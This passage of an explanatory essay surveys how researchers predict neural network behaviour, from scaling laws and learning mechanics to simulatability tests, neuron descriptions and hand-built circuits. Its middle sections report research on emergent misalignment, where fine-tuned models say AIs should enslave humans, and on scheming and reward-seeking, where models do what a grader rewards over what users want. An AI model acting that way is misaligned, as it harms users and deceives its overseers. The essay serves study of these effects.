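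Lillicrap and Kording thought it might eventually be possible to understand an image-recognition network, and that this would certainly be easier than understanding a brain, because researchers can run any experiment they like on the network. They also thought it might be impossible, in which case somebody should look for a proof, or that people might never manage it but a future AI could. Meanwhile, they advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

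### Arguing about a word, and about the facts

Much of this dispute would disappear if both sides stopped using the word "understand". Guest and colleagues would say that designers know a network's structure, its purpose and its target function, and hardly anyone would object. The other side would say that designers can't list the steps by which a large language model turns most questions into answers, and the preprint's argument doesn't contradict this.

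The word "mechanistic" causes similar trouble. The preprint uses it for the structure that engineers design. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually mean the kind of explanation that Watt gave of the Glasgow engine. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen in which a mechanism always performs some function, so whether engineers know a network's mechanism depends on which function is meant. They know the whole mechanism for multiplying matrices, but they know the mechanism for adding 36 and 59 correctly only if they can say which parts of the network handle the digits and how.

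Problems arise when someone uses the easier sense of "understand" to answer a question about the harder one. A hospital that asks whether anyone understands a diagnostic network probably wants to know what the network relies on and when it will fail. Its designers would be wrong to answer "Yes, we built it", even though that is true in the sense Guest and colleagues prefer.

Two factual questions remain that no definition will settle. One is whether anyone now has a usable account of how a large network does what it does. Nobody has one for a whole network. David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the insides of AI models, told Mounk in an interview for Persuasion that how a network does its task internally is still a mystery. He said researchers can record billions of signals from a network in minutes but then struggle to make sense of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026)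 also calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters "an unsolved problem".

The other question is whether a usable account exists. Finding one good account of an ability proves that there is one, but repeated failures don't prove that there isn't, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Before anyone found the rotation method, a researcher could have listed thousands of sums that a language model gets right and concluded that it had simply memorised many of them.

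## What the training recipe lets researchers predict

A company training a large language model has to choose the model's size and data before there are any weights to study, so it relies on known principles and its experience with smaller models. These are enough to forecast some quantities very well, but not always the ones users care about most.

### Forecasting the loss

Researchers do best at forecasting the loss. For a language model, this is the average of −ln p over many tokens of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls along smooth curves, called *scaling laws*, as models and data sets grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

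L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can be certain what word comes next in a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

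DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99 for Gopher, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of data. A model a quarter of Gopher's size, with 70 billion weights, takes roughly as much computing to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94, so it should be better than Gopher. DeepMind trained this model, Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

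OpenAI made a longer-range forecast for GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on company code excluded from the training data. OpenAI's technical report describes the forecast as highly accurate.

The formula has held up better than Hoffmann's constants. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered many of the original data points from a chart and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The two sets of constants give similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 with Hoffmann's and 1.97 with the revised ones. But for a model with 100 times Chinchilla's weights and 100 times its data, Hoffmann's constants give 1.75, while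 the revised ones imply that no model of this kind can get below 1.817.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that no theory yet lets researchers reliably calculate the exponents in scaling laws from the data and the architecture. Researchers have often attributed the exponents to the structure of the data, but recent work suggests that the architecture and the exact rule for updating the weights may matter too. For now, engineers can design with scaling laws only after measuring them, as with Durand and Lesley's propeller charts.

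### From the loss to a single ability

The loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, so a large change in one skill can barely affect it. If one token in 1,000 comes from a record of a chess game, a model that suddenly learned to play might cut its loss on those tokens by 1.0, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.001.

The way people score a skill can also make it seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole number right is q¹⁰, which is 0.1 percent when q is 50 percent, 35 percent when q is 90 percent, and 90 percent when q is 99 percent. As q rose, someone who marked only complete answers would see almost no correct ones for a long time, and then what looked like a new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many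 of the leaps reported in language models come from such all-or-nothing marking.

If that were the whole problem, forecasters could predict q and calculate the rest. Sometimes they can do something similar. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. But it also described a task on which the trend had misled people, which was to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, even if the person lost. Several earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

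Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that performance followed the expected kind of trend on only 39 percent of the tasks they examined. Schaeffer and others had already identified one reason, which is that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer, while the loss depends only on the probability of the right one. Two models with the same loss can therefore get different scores.

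### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think scaling laws are an early part of a larger theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. In this theory, the slopes of the loss determine how a network's weights change during training, much as forces determine how an object moves through space. Researchers can record every weight and slope during training, so they think the obstacle is the complexity of the process rather than an inability to observe it.

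They want the theory to make numerical predictions about training, the finished weights, the network's internal activity and its performance. Most of these would be predictions of coarse averages. They compare a theory that described everything to a map the size of the world.

Some of the evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Taking the ReLUs out of a network leaves only matrix multiplications. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out how such a network learns, under some simplifying assumptions, and showed that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. If it trained on facts about living things, for example, it would learn to tell animals from plants before it learned to tell birds from fish. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler patterns first.

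Other evidence began with a surprising experimental result. In a network with one weight, w, and a loss of (λ/2)w², λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is λw, so a gradient descent step with step size η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w shrinks toward 0. If λ is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w swings ever more widely. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

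Real networks can train at this boundary. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a typical network trains on its whole data set at each step, the sharpest curvature of its loss rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge because the swings, once they begin, push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. So someone who picks a step size of 0.01 can predict that the curvature will end up near 200, without knowing what the network is learning.

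The theory also has practical uses. The best step size normally changes with a network's width, and searching for it on a very large model would be too expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best step size stays almost the same at any width. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Yang's team tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion.

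One exception to the focus on averages involves diffusion models, which are image generators that start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that two diffusion models with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. In 2024 Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli studied some small image generators of this kind. They assumed that each part of the picture depends only on its neighbourhood and that the network treats every position alike. From these assumptions and the training images, they calculated which picture a network would make from a given sample of noise, and the networks' pictures closely matched. They predicted single outputs from an explanation without having to examine the network's internals, but nobody has done the same for a large language model.

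Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still plays little role in the daily work of training networks, and that most of the averages one could measure don't seem to follow a simple law.

### The comparison with a gas

Simon and colleagues often compare learning mechanics to the physics of gases. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant, 8.314 in standard units. One mole of gas at 300 K in a 25-litre tank should have a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, which is close to atmospheric pressure. We can work this out without knowing where any molecule is. But the law can't tell us where a given molecule will be a second from now, after it has collided with others billions of times. In the same way, a scaling law can predict a model's average loss on a billion tokens, but not how it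 will answer a particular question.

Theorists can simplify a network by treating each layer as having infinitely many units, much as physicists derive the gas law by treating the number of molecules as infinite. They can then describe the whole population of units at once instead of following each one. In the first version of this theory, each unit's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the network couldn't learn to detect anything new. With a different choice of scale, units learn to specialise in different features of the data, as they do in real networks.

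But once units have specialised, they are no longer interchangeable the way atoms are. Lillicrap and Kording gave a similar reason for doubting that brains are like gases. They accepted that a rough summary of a brain might be useful, for instance to predict how people move their eyes, but doubted that any short description could do what a brain does.

Researchers in learning mechanics mostly study how networks learn, which is what Lillicrap and Kording recommended, and don't promise that kind of description. Lillicrap and Kording's objection is therefore weak against scaling laws but much stronger against the hope that similar laws will describe what a particular network has learned.

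### Insecure code

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, in *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

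The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions the team had fixed in advance, about 6 percent were harmful. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

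Betley's team also trained GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not change in this way. The most informative comparison used insecure code again, but the user asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. That model gave almost no harmful answers either. The two insecure data sets were the same size and had the same kind of code in the answers, so a formula that contains only N and D gives the same prediction for both. What the code implied about the assistant's character apparently mattered.

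Experts had not expected this result. Because results can seem obvious in hindsight, Betley's team ran an informal survey before publishing. They showed researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who later in 2025 trained models on bad advice and got harmful answers up to 40 percent of the time, also wrote that experts had found the effect highly unexpected.

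Even researchers who know about the effect can't easily predict it in a new model, because it seems to depend on the model's earlier training. Some of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that were first trained to have a certain character, then trained with RL that rewarded misbehaviour. Extreme answers of the kind Betley found never exceeded 0.5 percent.

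In the same experiments, character training had given the models a liking for cheese and a preference for American options. Researchers then applied RL with harmless prompts and no reward for dropping either preference. Across different versions of the training, the preference for cheese stayed between 90 and 99.7 percent, while the preference for American options ended up between 18.8 and 89 percent. Even someone who knew every step of the recipe would have had to run it to learn that the two preferences would respond so differently.

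Developers may be able to put such effects to good use. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained with RL for traits such as truthfulness. After harmful training, its scores on three broad tests of good behaviour fell by 0.26 points less than those of a model without any RL. On two health tests, which were closer to the harmful training, the difference was only 0.07. The comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits were responsible, since a lot of RL of any kind might have had a similar effect.

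### Predicting which traits spread

In May 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, announced that it would now mainly study how trends in training shape behaviour. Until then it had mostly tested current models for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals their developers don't want. It made the change because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", according to *Apollo Update May 2026*.

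Some of RL's effects on a network are quite regular. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that one small part of the change in the weights accounts for almost all the improvement in reasoning, and that this part grows linearly. But that finding is about how well a model reasons, and Apollo wanted to know which habits it picks up during training.

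A toy case shows the basic pressure. Suppose a model shows some trait with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is the only number that training can change. If attempts with the trait earn an average reward of r₁ and the others earn r₀, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If the trait increases the reward by 0.1, the slope is 0.025 when the model shows the trait half the time and about 0.001 when it shows it 1 percent of the time. So a useful trait spreads slowly while it is rare, and a trait that doesn't affect the reward doesn't spread at all. Real networks follow this pattern much less neatly, because the same weights affect many traits. For example, Betley's model produced statements in favour of enslaving humans, although none of its training examples favoured it.

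In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a general framework for these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It divides the change in how often a model shows a trait into the contributions of different training pressures and quantifies each one. They tested it on models of several sizes and in several RL set-ups. The framework predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

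A strategy of that kind is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that, whether or not users want it. Suppose a model practises 10,000 times. If all the practice is on one type of task, a trick that works only on that type can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the practice is spread evenly over 100 types, each such trick can be rewarded only 100 times, but reward-seeking can still be rewarded 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, it beats the other strategies if the training is varied enough, and the variety required rises roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

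The decomposition is an advance on arguing about these pressures in words, but dividing up a past change is easier than forecasting one. Forecasting would require knowing the size of each pressure before the training run, including the pressures on traits nobody has thought to measure.

Two experiments also tested directly whether reward-seeking grows during RL. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one RL run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published by the blogger vigji in December 2026, describes an attempt to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RL. The effect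 did not appear. The two models were trained with different recipes, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but anyone forecasting the next model's behavior would have to know which differences mattered.

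## Predicting a trained network's behaviour from an explanation

Once a network has been trained, researchers can study it directly instead of predicting its behaviour only from how it was trained. They can write an explanation of what it does and test whether the explanation helps people predict its output on new inputs. They call a network *simulatable* to the extent that people can make such predictions without running it.

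### How a simulatability test works

Suppose a network that sorts photographs of huskies and wolves has learned from its training pictures to answer "wolf" whenever there is snow in the background. A participant in the test, who doesn't know this, looks at some photographs with the network's answers beside them. She then predicts its answers to 20 new photographs, half of which the network gets wrong. She assumes that it recognises the animals as she does, so she predicts "wolf" for every wolf and "husky" for every husky. Her predictions match the network's answers for 10 of the 20 photographs.

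She then looks at the first set of photographs again with heat maps highlighting the parts that most affected the network's answer. The highlights fall on the background and hardly ever on the animal. When she predicts the answers to the 20 test photographs again, she gets 18 right, or 90 percent. The score for the explanations is her gain in accuracy, 40 percentage points. Other researchers show the explanations to a separate group of people and compare the two groups. Some of them divide the accuracies instead of subtracting, which here would give 90/50 = 1.8.

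The participant doesn't get heat maps for the test photographs, because an explanation of an answer can give the answer away. The test set also needs many photographs that the network gets wrong. If the network were right about 19 of the 20 photographs, she could score 95 percent at the start just by identifying the animals, and a perfect explanation could add only 5 percentage points.

In the *counterfactual* version of the test, participants see an input, the network's answer and an explanation of that answer. They then predict the network's answer to an edited input, such as the same husky on grass instead of snow. This version is closer to what Woodward requires of an explanation, because participants have to predict the effect of a change.

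### Tests on people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to separate the effect of explanations from that of the examples that come with them. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice. All had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

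The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs on slight variations of an input, and lists the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor looks for a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network's output almost always stays the same. The Decision Boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output, and the Prototype method shows the known example that the input most resembles. The Composite method combines all four.

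LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 points either way. Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. No other method had a clear effect. The study made 20 such comparisons. We would expect about one to look significant even if no explanation helped, so neither result is very secure. The intervals are also wide enough that the study may have missed some real benefits.

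In one failure, the network judged a sentence positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but negative when an edit changed these to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". After students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions of this switch were right, no better than before. According to Anchor's rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive answer likely, but the rule gave no guidance about sentences without that word, such as the edited one.

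The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more useful for prediction. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the accuracy of the students' predictions. Students rated the Composite explanations among the best, although these had no clear effect on their predictions. People make a similar mistake when they overrate their understanding of zips. Developers therefore can't find out whether an explanation works by asking users if they like it.

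In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that people who predict the same items twice may improve just through practice. Their title adapts the sentence on Feynman's blackboard, and they hold that we understand a network's rules if we can use them to predict its output. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one of eight groups. Six groups saw heat maps, each from a different method. A seventh saw no explanations. An eighth saw heat maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, made without the network, in case any heat map would make people pay more attention. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and then predicted the network's answers to seven new ones.

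The experiment used three sets of pictures. The first was a real version of the husky and wolf problem, with a network that relied on the background. The second showed leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. The third, from the large photograph collection ImageNet, showed kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the heat maps helped.

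| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who saw Grad-CAM explanations predicted about 82 percent of the answers on huskies and wolves, compared with 62 percent for people who saw no explanations. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave a statistically significant benefit on those images, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on the leaves. None of the methods helped on the foxes, where Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, had the lowest score of all.

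The fox heat maps were about as faithful as the others by a standard check, which deletes the pixels that a heat map marks as most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Across the other two datasets, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues think the problem is that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. People can easily recognise snow once it is highlighted. But if the highlights fall on the ears of both kinds of fox, people still have to work out whether the network is responding to the ears' shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heat maps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike.

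So a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. The explanation may be true but leave out information the predictor needs, or it may be too complicated for the predictor to use, as a printout of the weights would be.

### Explaining single neurons

These experiments dealt with explanations of a network's final answers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Nick Cammarata (who also wrote *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*) and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) applied the same idea to individual neurons, and used a language model both to explain and to predict. They had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that OpenAI had published in 2019.

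*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps. GPT-4 first receives five passages of 64 tokens each on which a neuron was most active, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, receives only this description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activities, sᵢ, and the real ones, aᵢ:

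r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages. If the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, r is 1. If they have nothing to do with it, r is close to 0.

The score depends heavily on the test passages. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but whose description mentions only "stop". Suppose the test passages contain 1,000 tokens, including 25 instances of "stop", and the simulator predicts 10 for each of these and 0 for everything else. If the feature's real activity is 10 on 20 of the 25 and 0 elsewhere, r is 0.89. If it is 10 on only 5 of them, r is 0.44. Because a neuron is rarely very active on random text, test passages usually include many on which it is. They therefore tend to resemble the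 first case, so an overly broad description can score well.

Even so, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly in 2023. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about a third of one percent) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the average score for one layer as 0.147. When the OpenAI team searched that layer for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe, the average rose to 0.718, which suggests that the low scores came partly from describing neurons individually. Scores also fell steeply as the model being explained got larger.

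Later methods score much higher. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the AI research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Meta's open chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An explainer model wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a simulator trained for the job picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people, and cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

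*NeuronScope* (2026) reported that several language-model agents working together on a neuron scored higher than methods that write a description in one pass. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to explain *features*, patterns of activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the network being explained. Some of these explainers beat the existing reference labels, and a model and its close variants explained that model's features better than other models did.

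The explained model, the simulator and the mix of test passages all changed between 2023 and 2024, so the higher scores don't show that descriptions became four times as good. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter by scoring features of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The average score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on which collection of text they used. The random choice of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores, while the design of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers often want to compare, accounted for less than 7 percent. When they drew new passages from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. Averages from one well-specified test are still informative, but a single neuron's score is not very reliable.

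### Language models in place of people

No group of volunteers could predict the activity of 307,200 neurons, and even tests of whole networks are expensive with people. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 for one method on one dataset. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the predictor instead of people and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7 in total.

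Each network in their study sorted texts into classes, for example sorting short biographies by profession. The explanations were *concepts*, patterns in the network's internal activity that the team labelled with the words that activated them most. GPT-4o-mini first read a description of the task and a list of the concepts that mattered for each class. In some versions it also saw example texts with the network's answers. It then predicted the network's answers to new texts. The methods for finding concepts ranked in much the same order with two other language models. Poché and colleagues admit there is no proof that they would rank the same way with people.

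Another approach is to train the predictor instead of prompting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one predictor with explanations and another without them, then scores the explanations by the difference in accuracy.

In *ConSim*, explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it could see the real names of the classes, and the team suspected that it was just doing the task itself. Some of the same researchers investigated this directly in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026). They repeated the experiment on six datasets with four newer open models as predictors, and added two more kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons.

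The test texts were chosen so that the network was wrong about half of them, so a predictor that ignored the network and always gave the true class would score 0.5. Yet predictors given only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the network's answers, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a predictor that matches all of the network's correct answers must also match at least 40 percent of its mistakes to reach 0.7. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled the predictors and the network.

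Explanations improved on this only slightly with three of the four predictors, and not at all with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the explanation often seemed to make no difference. For a network that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" contained words like "Ph.D." and "Professor", marked as evidence against the class. Another method's concept contained "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", marked as evidence for it. Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the predictor to imitate the network, even where it would disagree, generally made the scores worse.

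The predictors may have ignored useful explanations because doing the task themselves was easier, or the explanations may have contained little that they didn't already know. The experiment can't completely separate these possibilities. But explanations helped most on the hardest task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance, as we would expect if predictors relied on their own knowledge whenever they could.

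*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A predictor that doesn't know which label means "surgeon" has to learn something from the examples or the explanations, but it may learn only what the label means. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless explanation that just gave the class name as the concept, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This explanation beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the network recognises surgeons.

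They recommend including this useless explanation in every such test as a baseline for methods to beat. They also recommend using more texts that the network gets wrong, choosing tasks that are new or difficult for the predictor, and reporting results from several predictors, with enough repetitions to show how large the effects are. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But a stronger model would also be better at the task, and could score even higher without an explanation.

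*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) documents a related weakness in the neuron scores. The files that OpenAI released in 2023 list, for each neuron, the five passages on which it was most active, followed by random ones. Chen tested a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none anywhere else. On 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 reading the descriptions. The rule relies on the order of the passages, which GPT-4 hadn't seen, but the result shows that a predictor that knows only which passages a neuron responds to, and nothing about the individual words, can outscore a simulator that has read the description.

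Chen found a larger gap in another common test, in which a language model reads a description and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. In stored tests on the public website Neuronpedia, passages that didn't fit had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that did. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given how many the non-fitting passages had, was right 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the descriptions. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the accuracy of the one original model he could still run barely changed, so that model had probably not been using the difference.

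The best check Chen describes is to deliberately give the predictor the wrong description. On passages cut at random points, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using the descriptions. Chen also wants researchers to report the best score a rule can get without using any description, and how much of each score comes from picking out words within a passage rather than picking out passages.

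### What a high score proves

Suppose a language model adds any two numbers below 100 correctly. Anyone with a calculator can predict every answer from the explanation "it returns the sum", so the explanation gets a perfect score on a test of prediction. But it doesn't describe how the network's parts produce the sum, so it is equally true whether the network uses a table, carries digits or rotates around a circle. Researchers couldn't make the test harder by including the network's mistakes, because it makes none. As models improve at a task, people and language models can predict their answers more accurately just by doing the task well.

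A summary can also fit every familiar input and fail on a new one. "It answers 'wolf' when there is snow" might predict a network's answers to thousands of photographs taken outdoors. But if the network responds to anything white in the lower half of the picture, it will also answer "wolf" for a husky photographed on a white studio floor, which the summary does not predict. The participants in the test could not have discovered this, because snow was the only white ground they had seen. The summary is still useful because it warns people not to rely on the network in winter.

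When OpenAI published its neuron descriptions, it acknowledged two limits. Even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because it only describes a correlation. The descriptions also covered what makes a neuron active but not what effect that activity has. Two neurons that are active on full stops would get the same description and score even if one helps the model begin the next word with a capital letter and the other helps it count sentences.

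Jing Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the text its description covered, and on nothing else. They then intervened on each neuron to check whether the concept in its description affected the model's output through it. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the most confidence had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second. Anyone using them to predict the effect of switching off a neuron would usually have been wrong.

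## Rebuilding small networks from an explanation

Nobody could build a network from OpenAI's neuron descriptions. But researchers have explained some smaller networks more fully, and in a few cases they have used the explanation to write a new set of weights.

### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from Google with about 7 million weights. It contains ten neurons that each respond to curved lines at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves.

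In the first layers, neurons respond to an edge at one angle in one small patch of the picture. Later layers join neighbouring edges into lines and slight bends, and a curve neuron adds up the lines that lie along its arc. A neuron for the top of a circle responds strongly to a line that climbs on the left, runs level in the middle and descends on the right. A straight horizontal line matches only the middle, so the neuron responds weakly to it. Rotating the whole pattern gives the neuron for the next orientation, so understanding one of the ten neurons is nearly enough to understand the rest.

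Chris Olah, a member of the team, then set the weights of a new network without looking at the original ones. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The team showed artificial curves of many radii and orientations to both sets of curve neurons, and the handwritten neurons responded approximately as the original ones did.

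The original handles colour and texture well, but the copy was worse at both. The account therefore covered the geometry of curve detection but not everything that makes it work on photographs. It also covered less than 1 percent of InceptionV1's weights. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

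### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues chose a network small enough to explain from input to output. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37. The team trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was a one-layer *transformer*, the architecture used in language models, in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

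The network places numbers around a circle. At frequency k, it places the number a at k × a/113 of a turn. With k = 14, the number 100 is at 12.389 turns. Dropping the whole turns leaves 0.389 of a turn, or 140.2 degrees. The same calculation puts 50 at 70.1 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle.

It then has to add the two angles, x and y, using only these sines and cosines. Two identities from school trigonometry make this possible:

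cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, the first one gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees, the sum of the two angles.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c. If z is the angle of c, the score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The number 37 is at 210.3 degrees too, so its score is cos 0 = 1, the highest possible. But at this frequency 45 is only 3.2 degrees away from 37 and scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network avoids this by doing the same calculation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

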